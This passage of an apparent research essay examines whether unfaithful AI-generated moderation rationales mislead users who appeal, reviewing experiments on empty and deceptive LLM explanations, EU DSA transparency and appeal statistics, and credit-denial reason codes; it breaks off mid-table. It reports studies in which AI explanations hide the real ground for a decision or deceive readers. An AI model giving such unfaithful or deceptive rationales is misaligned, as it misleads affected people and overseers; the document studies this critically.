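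Instructions may help reviewers decide appeals. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. An appeals team could similarly require the reviewer to answer the user's specific objection before upholding a removal, and not count the extra time against the reviewer.

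## Whether unfaithful rationales mislead the people who read them

A false reason can persuade someone to accept a wrong decision, lead them to argue about something that didn't affect it, or hide a reason the platform should never have used. For example, suppose the system removed the bus post only because it contains the word "cockroaches", and a language model wrote the notice afterwards.

The notice might state that people may quote an insult only to criticise the person who said it, whereas this user criticised the other passengers. Meta's policy has no such condition and requires only that the user's intention be clear. But the distinction sounds official, so the user gives up on a good case.

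Alternatively, the notice might list "attacks private individuals: yes" and highlight the sentence about the passengers' shame. The user then uses the appeal to explain, correctly, that nobody could identify the passengers, but this doesn't draw the reviewer's attention to the quotation. A failed appeal may also count towards a penalty for unfounded complaints.

Suppose the user's dialect was the deciding factor, because the model had wrongly learned to associate it with hate. The notice lists a protected group and a dehumanising comparison, and both are in the post. The user may even win an appeal by pointing to the quotation, but they never learn that dialect played a part, and the model removes their next post for the same reason.

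Most experiments with empty or false explanations measure whether people accept wrong answers. Fewer examine explanations that hide the real grounds for a decision, and researchers have barely studied what people argue when they contest a decision after reading such explanations.

### Accepting a wrong answer

An explanation can change what people do even if it has no content. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1978 experiment in which psychologists asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if the person asking claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the only reason given was that the person asking had to make copies.

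Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations with a mock diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw empty explanations, for example that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Four of them chose the salad, as did four of the ten who saw real explanations. None of the ten who saw no explanations chose it.

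These groups are too small to show a reliable effect. Still, the four people in the empty-explanation group set aside something they knew about the mother because an algorithm had calculated the recommendation. A moderation notice that reads "we removed your post because our system found a violation" contains about as much information as the explanation they received.

There is more evidence on whether false explanations mislead readers. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their ratings. A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation written by GPT-3 raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong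 verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, adding the explanation made the change in belief over 40% larger.

The researchers also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They hadn't preregistered this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to lower their rating when an honest explanation confirms the doubt.

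*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier preprint of the work, reports that explanations for false headlines were 0.35 points less persuasive when the verdict wouldn't have followed from them even if they had been true. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines slightly more among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the headline's topic.

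Users are unlikely to detect a false concept list by looking for bad logic, because the decision follows from the findings by design. They have to notice that a finding is false.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who couldn't check an AI's answers themselves. Participants judged the AI's solutions to difficult science and mathematics problems and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Half of the solutions were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The table covers three of the groups, and its figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy.

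| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative. Their own figures support a milder judgement, because acceptance rose mainly for correct answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about five judgements in a hundred, which could be chance in groups this small. More clearly, people rejected more wrong answers when they also saw the case against them. For the bus post, a balanced notice might add that the next sentence criticises the passengers for staying silent. That kind of fact also helped participants in the *ComplLLM* experiment.

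Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw each answer in isolation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. Appellants are in the same position, because they receive one notice and have nothing to compare it with.

### When genuine explanations lead people astray

An explanation can also mislead without being false. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. An AI then gave its answer, which was right only half the time because the researchers had tampered with some of its inputs. About half the participants also saw explanations from SHAP, a standard method that estimates how much each feature of the car pushed the prediction up or down.

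The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct answer to follow wrong advice. People who found the AI more transparent did so more often overall (a net association of +0.17 on a standardised scale). In the statistical model, finding the AI transparent was directly linked to following wrong advice less often (−0.26). But it was also linked to believing the AI was competent and holding it responsible for the outcome, and these together were linked to following wrong advice more often (+0.43).

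This evidence against explanations is weaker than it may seem. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI, so participants' existing trust in the AI may have led them to rate it as more transparent. The correlation between seeing explanations and following wrong advice was 0.105, too small to be statistically significant with 200 people.

The finding about responsibility probably applies more to reviewers than to appellants. A user whose post was removed has good reason to hold the platform responsible and keep looking for its mistake, but a reviewer who sees a clear list of findings may feel that the system has already made the decision and check it less carefully.

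### Leaving out the real ground

For *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations.

Only 9% of the students who saw the model's actual rules trusted it, and only 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender did. When the explanation left out race and gender, 70% trusted the model, and 88% did when it also added factors the students considered relevant, such as earlier failures to appear in court. Each group had only about ten people, but the differences are large, and the students' written comments showed that they were looking for race and gender.

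The misleading explanations still matched at least 97% of the model's predictions, because other features, such as whether someone owned a house, stood in for the missing ones. The researchers proved that an explanation can match every prediction and still name the wrong feature. Suppose that in a platform's test data, every post in one dialect contains a particular slur and no other post does. A notice that gives the slur as the reason would then fit every decision of a model that reacts only to the dialect. A platform therefore can't show that its reasons are faithful just by showing that they predict its decisions.

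Letting people ask questions seemed to help. Another six students could explore several explanations of the bail model, such as by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result supports Huang and Grote's proposal to let people ask a model their own questions. A user who gets a single moderation notice can't ask whether dialect affected the decision.

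Showing people a suspicious reason for a decision doesn't by itself help them find the wrong decisions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) studied people who predicted occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted job-relevant words. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. When the explanation seemed relevant to the job, participants tended to accept errors that matched gender stereotypes.

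The participants were reacting to how respectable the reasons looked. A notice that mentioned dialect would probably lead people to appeal whether or not their posts broke the rules. That would still be useful because it would expose a defect in the system, but a reviewer would have to judge each post separately.

### When people resist

People don't accept every explanation they read. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that when an image classifier's explanations made little sense to people, they significantly underestimated its accuracy. Such doubt could help an appellant. Someone who learns that the word "cockroaches" alone triggered the removal may well conclude that the system doesn't understand what posts mean, and appeal.

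But people here discounted an explanation that looked strange, and strange explanations can be faithful. The faithful explanation for the bus post is that the system reacted to one word. A polished paragraph about quotation and intent looks much more reasonable, so people following the same instinct would distrust the true explanation and believe the false one.

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct opposing evidence. Eighty people guessed whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then saw the predictions of a supposed AI. Half of them also saw explanations that ChatGPT had built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Seven of the 40 people who saw these bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, as did ten of the 40 who didn't. The difference wasn't significant, but there was no sign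 that the explanations made the advice more persuasive.

Participants committed to their own answers before they saw the AI's, and most stuck with them. People who appeal have similarly already decided that the post was fine. Still, most of the participants who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, and none pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about. Among the few who completed a trust questionnaire, those who had seen explanations also reported slightly more trust.

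A user can therefore reject a decision while believing the false reason given for it. In an appeal, such a user would be determined but would argue about the wrong thing. The Eurovision experiment couldn't detect this harm because participants didn't have to write objections.

What people already know also affects how much they trust wrong answers. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 participants rated their trust in AI answers from 1 to 7. When participants said they had relied on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Participants also trusted wrong answers much less than right ones when the questions were easy.

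The user who wrote the bus post knows whose words it quotes and why, so a false finding about the quotation should be fairly easy to reject. The user knows much less about how the platform interprets its rules, so an invented condition, such as a requirement to criticise the speaker, is harder to spot and probably more likely to end a valid appeal. A link to the exact policy text would help because the user could then check the rule as well as the finding. *In Search of Verifiability (2023)* argues more generally that explanations help people decide only to the extent that people can use them to check the answer.

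Checking a notice doesn't help when the notice is true but incomplete. In the dialect example, the user can compare every listed finding with the post and still learn nothing about dialect. A leaky concept model can produce such a notice, but most of the experiments used explanations that contained false statements or no information.

### A false reason can still lead to a good appeal

Suppose the notice for the bus post lists "quoted to condemn: no", although the model's decision depended only on the word "cockroaches". The user objects that the post does quote the insult to condemn it. A reviewer applies the policy to the post and restores it. The stated reason was unfaithful, but it led the user to the argument that mattered under the policy.

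There is a good argument for showing concepts even when their link to the decision is uncertain. A notice that only names a rule is unlikely to mislead anyone about the cause, but it may leave the user with nothing to say in an appeal. If a person decides every appeal afresh, the notice mainly needs to raise the right question about the post.

As with leakage, the benefit disappears if the platform reruns the model instead, and it shrinks if the reviewer considers only the disputed finding or defers to the system's reasons. The unfaithful list also has to include the relevant concept, so a user who sees only "attacks private individuals" doesn't benefit.

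False reasons can also spoil the appeals data that a platform could otherwise use to improve its system, and a successful appellant won't notice this. If the platform records the case as a mistake about quotation, its engineers may spend months improving how the model recognises quotations while the model keeps removing posts that contain "cockroaches".

### From advice to penalties

None of the participants in these experiments had lost a post, an account or anything else because of the decision they were judging, though some could earn a bonus. The tasks were planning someone else's lunch, guessing car prices, rating headlines and considering whether courts should use a bail model.

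A real penalty could make people harder to mislead, because users who feel wronged look for faults in the explanation. Pan and colleagues found that Facebook users judged a moderation decision largely by whether they agreed with it. The experiments may therefore overstate how often a plausible explanation stops someone from appealing.

Other differences suggest that a false rationale may have more influence in moderation than in these experiments. Readers can weigh an adviser's explanation against their own judgement, but a platform wrote the rules and has already enforced its decision. Participants in most of these experiments could reject an answer with a click, whereas contesting a moderation decision takes effort, so someone who only half believes a false reason might still decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble.

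The results transfer more easily to reviewers, who, like the study participants, judge decisions about other people. But the evidence conflicts even for reviewers, because a wrong explanation misled crowdworkers in *BiasX* while wrong explanations didn't noticeably mislead Snapchat's moderators.

### The missing experiment

No study seems to have directly tested whether leaky concept lists mislead appellants. None of these experiments used a concept model with measured leakage or involved people contesting their own penalties.

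To find out whether an unfaithful notice misleads people, researchers have to keep the post and the decision the same and vary the notice. Comparing appeals against a leaky model with appeals against a non-leaky one won't show this if both models display the same list, because users would read identical words and have no reason to react differently.

Researchers would first need a model whose hidden reason for its decisions they know. They could train a concept bottleneck model on labels that rate posts without capital letters as more hateful than they are. Lower-case writing would then stand in for dialect without involving a real minority. The researchers would measure the leakage with Makonnen and colleagues' method. They would also select wrongly removed posts that would be restored if the model ignored the missing capitals, but not if someone corrected only its finding on quotation.

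Participants would write a short post about a mildly rude remark they had overheard and why they objected to it. A removal would cost them a $2 bonus, and an appeal would take several minutes. Some participants would instead receive a ready-made post that really did break the rules, with the same bonus at stake. Each person whose post came down would see one of three notices, chosen at random:

| Notice | Content |
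|---|---|
| Rule only | The name of the broken rule |
| Displayed concepts | The findings that the leaky model would normally show, including "quoted to condemn: no" |
| Tested cause | The same findings, plus a statement that the missing capital letters changed the result |

The researchers would record who appealed. Independent judges, who would not know which notice each person had seen, would score whether each appeal identified a real error. Half of the appeals would go to a reviewer who applied the rules afresh. For the other half, a reviewer would enter any justified correction and rerun the model. At the end, the researchers would ask participants what they thought had caused the removal, to test whether the notice had hidden the improper ground.

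The groups would have to be much larger than in most experiments so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the appeal rate from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 390 wrongly treated people per notice, or nearly 1,200 in total.

If fewer wrongly treated people appealed after seeing the displayed concepts than after seeing only the rule, the list would be discouraging valid appeals, and the platform shouldn't use it. If they appealed as often and won before human reviewers but lost when the model ran again, the platform could keep the list as long as a person decided the appeals. If they won but still blamed the quotation, the platform would need its own tests to find the bias about capital letters, because users' appeals wouldn't reveal it.

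## What platform notices say and how appeals turn out

Large platforms issue millions of statements of reasons a day in the EU, and users contest tens of millions of decisions a year. These records cover real penalties, unlike most experiments on explanations. But platforms didn't assign reasons to users at random, so a difference in outcomes can have many causes.

### The reasons platforms file

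Platforms must send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public Transparency Database. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million entries from ten days in November 2023. The platforms cited their own terms in 99.8% of the entries and the law in the rest, so nearly everyone who appeals depends on how well the platform explains its own rules.

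The database form has a mandatory field of up to 5,000 characters for the facts and circumstances behind the decision. Facebook and Instagram used about 50 characters, choosing between two stock sentences, one for content and one for accounts, that both ended "was determined to violate terms of use". In 98.5% of its entries, TikTok used a stock sentence stating only that the decision followed from its own investigations. A user could infer from this that nobody had reported the post, but not what was wrong with it.

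Another field names the rule that the user broke. Some platforms were more specific here than others.

| Platform | Rules named for breaches of its terms |
|---|---|
| Facebook | Section 3.2 of its terms (every entry) |
| Instagram | The section "How You Can't Use Instagram" (every entry) |
| TikTok | Harassment and bullying (33%), community guidelines (26%), hate speech and hateful behaviour (8%), and others |
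| Pinterest | Adult content (87%), hateful activities (5%), graphic violence (3%), and others |
| Google Shopping | Promotional overlay on an image (37%), advertising based on sexual interests (21%), and others |

If Facebook had removed the bus post that month, the database entry would have cited section 3.2 and stated that the post broke the terms. An entry for a nude photograph would have had the same wording. On TikTok, the entry might have named the hate speech rule. That would narrow the dispute to one policy but wouldn't show that the system missed a quotation.

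AliExpress was an exception. It told one seller that the brand name on a listing was wrong, and another that a product looked too much like a particular logo. Sellers can check findings like these against their own listings. AliExpress gave detailed explanations for about 173,000 decisions on illegal products in the ten days, so a platform can be specific even when it makes many decisions. But most of the explanations were in Chinese, so they would have helped few European customers.

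Kaushal and colleagues doubt that users can build a well-argued case from the generic entries, and they leave open whether such entries meet the legal requirement to be clear and specific.

The structured fields in the database entries add little information. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 353 million entries from eight social media platforms over the database's first 100 days. Platforms had to choose one of 14 broad categories for each decision. On five of the eight, the most common choice was "scope of platform service", which covers nudity, banned goods and age restrictions. Platforms could also add keywords from a list of 55, but Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn never did. YouTube added a keyword to about 83% of its entries, but always chose "other".

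The notice a user receives may contain more than the database entry, such as a copy of the post, but there is less evidence about notices. In a complaint against Facebook, the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) argues that users get only generic explanations and often can't tell why a post or account broke the rules. The group is arguing a case, so its examples may not be typical, but its description fits the database entries and the TikTok notice Illingworth received, which only referred to the community guidelines.

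Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025 with the first platform reports in a standard EU format. They found that many of the earlier problems remained and that the two sets of records often disagreed. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database contained only about 170,000.

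The records also conflict about automation, which a statement of reasons has to disclose. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because the entries showed X acting on the day each post appeared. If the notices contain the same errors, an appellant can't tell whether to suspect a careless moderator or a faulty classifier.

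### A text box for Meta's appellants

In October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta wasn't letting Facebook and Instagram users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The appeal process didn't appear to let users explain their case or supply evidence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (*Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Meta denied breaking the law. Stroebele Romero (*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026) gives the example of people who couldn't attach documents to prove that a Facebook page was theirs.

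On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to implement them (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Most of the commitments make it easier to report illegal content. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users who contest a removal or demotion will also get a text box to explain their case and can attach up to three files.

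With these changes, the person who wrote the bus post could have explained the quotation, and the Instagram user whose poem lost one of its eight images could have sent the reviewer the other seven. The Instagram user would have had to combine several images in one file to stay within the limit.

It is unclear whether anyone reads the new material. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship and has documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year. She told Stroebele Romero that Meta should explain who will check the evidence and how much of that work it will automate. The Commission said that closing this part of the case doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant with all the relevant rules.

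None of the reported changes concerns the notice itself. Users will have room to make an argument but may still have to guess the reason for the decision they are appealing. Even with a long text box, an appeal that begins "I don't know what I did wrong" gives the reviewer little useful information.

Complaint handling is a weak point at other companies too. The consultancy KPMG reviewed the independent audits that the DSA requires and found that content moderation duties received the most negative audit opinions in 2024/25. It identified internal complaints as one of the main problem areas.

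### How often platforms reverse their decisions

The 30% reversal rate for the EU's 165 million contested decisions comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* (2026) adds up the platforms' own figures for July to December 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome, or 39.1%.

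| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Two other large services, evidently Facebook and Instagram, reversed 30.1% and 39.9%.

The difference between 30% and 39.1% could reflect which complaints were counted, rather than more mistakes by platforms or better arguments by users. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes, so Maynard left them out of the rate. Counting them as not reversed would lower the rate to about 28%. If the Commission's total includes complaints like these, its figure and Maynard's could be compatible.

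Both figures come from platforms' own reports. The services Maynard lists individually account for only about 41 million of the 45.3 million complaints, so the total is best treated as approximate. It covers a single half-year, and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists newer reports from most large platforms, published in August 2026.

On some platforms, a reversal may not mean that the original decision was wrong. Google Shopping's most common objection to listings in 2023 was promotional text over a product image. A seller can delete the text and ask Google to relist the product. If Google counts that as a reversal, the seller has obtained recourse without anyone finding an error in the original decision. This could explain part of the very high reversal rates at shopping services, where sellers can often fix what the platform objected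 to.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Maynard calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate", though it can still be very far from the true error rate because people who appeal aren't a random sample of people whose posts were removed.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly (all figures here are invented). Users appeal 30% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the other 900, which makes 30 + 45 = 75 appeals. Reviewers decide every appeal correctly, so they grant 30. The reversal rate is 40%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong.

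In general, let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and b the share of everyone else who appeals. With perfect review, the reversal rate R is

R = ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

A change in R can therefore come from the classifier, which affects e, or from users, who determine a and b. A better notice should mainly affect users, perhaps by showing more wrongly treated people that they have a case and more of the others that they don't. If a rises to 50% and b falls to 2% while e stays the same, reviewers grant 50 of 68 appeals, or about 74%.

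| What changes | Good appeals | Bad appeals | Reversal rate | Wrong removals never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 45 | 40% | 70 |
| Notices become more useful | 50 | 18 | 74% | 50 |
| Notices discourage two thirds of all appellants | 10 | 15 | 40% | 90 |
| The classifier makes 60 errors instead of 100 | 18 | 47 | 28% | 42 |

The platform with the useful notices corrected 20 more mistakes, but anyone who read its reversal rate as an error rate would think it had become much worse. The discouraging notices are more worrying because they leave the reversal rate unchanged. A polished but false rationale could persuade most wrongly treated users to give up, and the platform's published reversal rate would stay the same as long as the rationale deterred other users in the same proportion.

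Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose that in the original example they correct only 60% of the wrong removals that are appealed and mistakenly restore 10% of the appealed posts that broke the rules. On average they would then grant 18 + 4.5 = 22.5 of the 75 appeals, or 30%. This matches the Commission's figure for the whole EU, but many other combinations of classifier errors, appeals and reviewer errors would produce the same figure.

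TikTok's published accuracy figures leave its actual error rate unclear. According to Trujillo and colleagues, TikTok took 258.7 million actions on its own initiative under its terms in the second half of 2025. It reported 97.6% precision for its moderation systems, meaning about 2.4% of what they flagged didn't break the rules. By Maynard's figures, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, equal to 2.8% of those actions. Appeals alone therefore led to slightly more reversals than the number of errors implied by the precision figure, even though TikTok received only about one complaint for every 17 actions.

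The two counts don't match exactly, because users can also complain about other decisions, such as a refusal to remove a post they reported. But a platform could produce a result like this by counting a removal as an error only when someone appeals successfully. Every wrongly removed post whose author gave up would then count as a correct decision, so a notice that discouraged appeals would make the classifier look more accurate.

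### Suspensions for unfounded complaints

Appealing is itself risky, because platforms can stop considering complaints from people who repeatedly file unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. By comparison, platforms suspended only 438 people for filing unfounded reports about other people's content.

These suspensions may help explain why YouTube reverses so few decisions. If each suspended person had filed two unfounded complaints in that half-year, those complaints would make up about 3 million of YouTube's 7 million. Without them, the reversal rate would be about 17% instead of 9.6%.

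YouTube may also suspend people too readily. A user who doesn't know what the platform found can easily file several complaints that don't address it. If the bus post had been one of a series of videos that quoted insults, its author might have filed five complaints about free speech without mentioning quotation, and then lost the right to have further complaints heard. A list of concepts could protect such a user by showing which argument is relevant.

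The figures don't show how many suspended users had good cases. To find out, an outside reviewer would have to check a random sample of the complaints that led to suspensions.

### What outside reviewers found

Users and organisations rarely take disputes outside the platform. In the second half of 2025, they took 14,989 to out-of-court dispute bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. By Maynard's count, 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that ended in a decision went against the platform.

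Most of the user wins behind Maynard's figure may come from cases in which nobody looked at the post, which would make the figure weaker evidence against the platforms' own reviews. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* counts such cases separately. Between April 2025 and March 2026, this certified dispute body overturned 1,714 decisions and upheld 1,193 after seeing the content. It made another 7,378 default decisions in users' favour without seeing the content. Users won 59% of the cases in which the Centre reviewed the content and 88% of all cases including defaults, which is close to Maynard's figure.

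Even the 59% is mostly about something other than wrongful removal.

| What the dispute was about | Decisions after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content that the platform had left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content that the platform had removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In the largest group, someone had reported a post and wanted the platform to remove it. Three civil society organisations that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of these reviewed cases, so those cases reflect what experienced organisations chose to contest. The Centre also reviewed 77 removals under hate speech rules, which are the cases closest to the bus post, and overturned 35 of them (45%).

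Some of the Centre's decisions depended on a single finding. TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, but the Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok implemented the decision. Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the photographer had blurred both nipples as Meta's policy requires. The Centre recommended limiting the photo to adults, and Meta restored it after the decision. If the notice had included the finding "uncovered nipples: yes", the photographer would have known exactly what to deny, and a reviewer could have checked the claim in seconds.

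The main obstacle at this stage is that the Centre often can't see the content. It received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the post that led to a suspension, or send only the text of the user's profile. The user wins these cases by default, whatever they argue, so an explanation of the original decision can't help them.

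Users who win by default often see no change, because dispute bodies can't force a platform to comply. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues discuss figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those that involved a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content, it had to decide 66% of cases without the information it needed. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and below 7% of those against Meta.

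Two of the article's writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they stand to gain if dispute bodies get a larger role. But how users argue does not easily explain the sharp difference between platforms, since the same body handled the cases under the same procedure. Part of the difference could come from the mix of disputes, such as the share about suspended accounts.

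Eder and colleagues also report that the dispute body starts a case by sending the user's explanation to the platform, which can correct its decision straight away. Such corrections resolved 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, although the rate ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. A user who knew which finding was wrong could point it out at this step, and the platform could check that finding without waiting for a ruling. The figures don't show whether platforms were responding to the users' explanations or just looking at the posts again.

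An external study for the Commission reached similar conclusions about the system's weaknesses. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, describes the mechanism as working and still developing. It identifies problems in five areas:

- which decisions dispute bodies can review;
- how platforms and dispute bodies exchange information about cases;
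- how platforms tell users that the bodies exist;
- the fees;
- whether platforms implement the decisions.

The study relied on legal analysis and consultations with platforms, regulators and dispute bodies. It didn't assess whether the largest platforms comply with the law. Most of its five areas concern the process around a decision rather than the reasons for it. For users who reach this stage, better cooperation from platforms would probably help more at first than better notices.

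### Whether different notices led to different outcomes

Comparing platforms can't isolate the effect of notices on appeals. In 2023 TikTok's notices usually named a particular rule, while Facebook's always cited the same section of its terms. In 2025 TikTok reversed a larger share of complaints than either of Meta's large platforms. However, the two sets of figures are two years apart, and the platforms host different content, automate different amounts of their work and may use different standards on appeal.

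For a useful comparison, a single platform would have to send different rationales to similar users and publish how their appeals turned out. None of the database studies, Maynard's tally or the dispute bodies' figures includes such a test. The Reddit field experiment came closest, but it varied the appeal form, not the reasons given for the ban. Platforms routinely test small changes to their products, so some may have run this kind of experiment privately.

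If Meta introduces its new text box at different times for different users, researchers could compare how many appeals succeed with and without an explanation from the user. That would measure how much it helps to let people argue their case, but Meta would also have to vary the notice for researchers to measure how much it helps to tell people what to argue about.

The DSA also lets researchers vetted by national regulators get internal data from the largest platforms to study certain risks, according to the European Commission. They could ask for removed posts together with the classifier's findings, the notice, any appeal and its result. They would need a random sample of all removals, including those that nobody contested, and an independent panel to judge which ones were wrong. With 1,000 posts, the panel could estimate an error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points.

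That estimate gives the number missing from the published figures. In the invented example, it would show that 70 users were wrongly treated and never got their posts back.

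## Credit, health insurance and welfare decisions that must state reasons

US lenders have had to give rejected applicants reasons since the 1970s, long before the DSA required platforms to explain removals. People can also appeal decisions by health insurers and welfare agencies. These fields show what happens when an institution has to reduce a complicated decision to a few standard reasons, although none of them uses concept lists for posts.

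### How a credit score becomes a few reasons

A lender that turns down an application must send an adverse action notice that gives specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons given must be the "principal" ones. Lenders commonly choose them from a standard list of coded reasons, such as "recent late payments". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes notices with at most four reasons and points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason.

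If a score is a simple sum of points, the lender can name the factors on which the applicant lost the most points. Choosing which factors to name is harder when they interact. For example, high utilization (using much of one's available credit) might matter only for people with a short credit history.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022) proposes a method for such models. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant and swaps in the rejected applicant's values one factor at a time, recording how much each swap worsens the score. Because a factor's effect can depend on the order of the swaps, the method averages each effect over every possible order. The factors with the largest averages become the principal reasons.

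*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how this can hide an error. In its example, a short history and high utilization together add 4 points to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. The factor the method swaps in first adds 0 and the second adds 4, so each averages 2 over the two possible orders.

| Factor | Average contribution | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
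|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Suppose the applicant missed approval by 3.5 points (an invented figure). Correcting either named factor wouldn't be enough for approval, but correcting utilization would. If the lender had the wrong utilization figure, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

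Ranking factors by the last column would fix this case but fail in others. If a model applies a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, correcting one leaves the whole penalty in place, so both score zero. A post with two insults, each sufficient for removal, raises the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues find that the rules on credit notices don't settle which ranking a lender should use.

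### The choice of comparison

The reasons also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Regulation B's official commentary allows comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example from simulated credit records, in which an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The model and the applicant's record stayed the same, but the main reason for the low score changed with the comparison group. It was the delinquency when the applicant was compared with a broad group who narrowly passed. It was revolving credit use when the applicant was compared with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

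Nair and colleagues illustrate their method with a very favourable reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one close to the cutoff, because an applicant needs to know where the application fell short of approval.

The same choice could determine whether a moderation notice is useful. The toy model for the bus post computes the score as 2G + 2D − 3Q − 3 and wrongly sets Q to 0. Because the score is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution is its weight times the difference in its value between the two posts.

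| The bus post compared with | Names a protected group (G) | Dehumanising comparison (D) | Quoted to condemn (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
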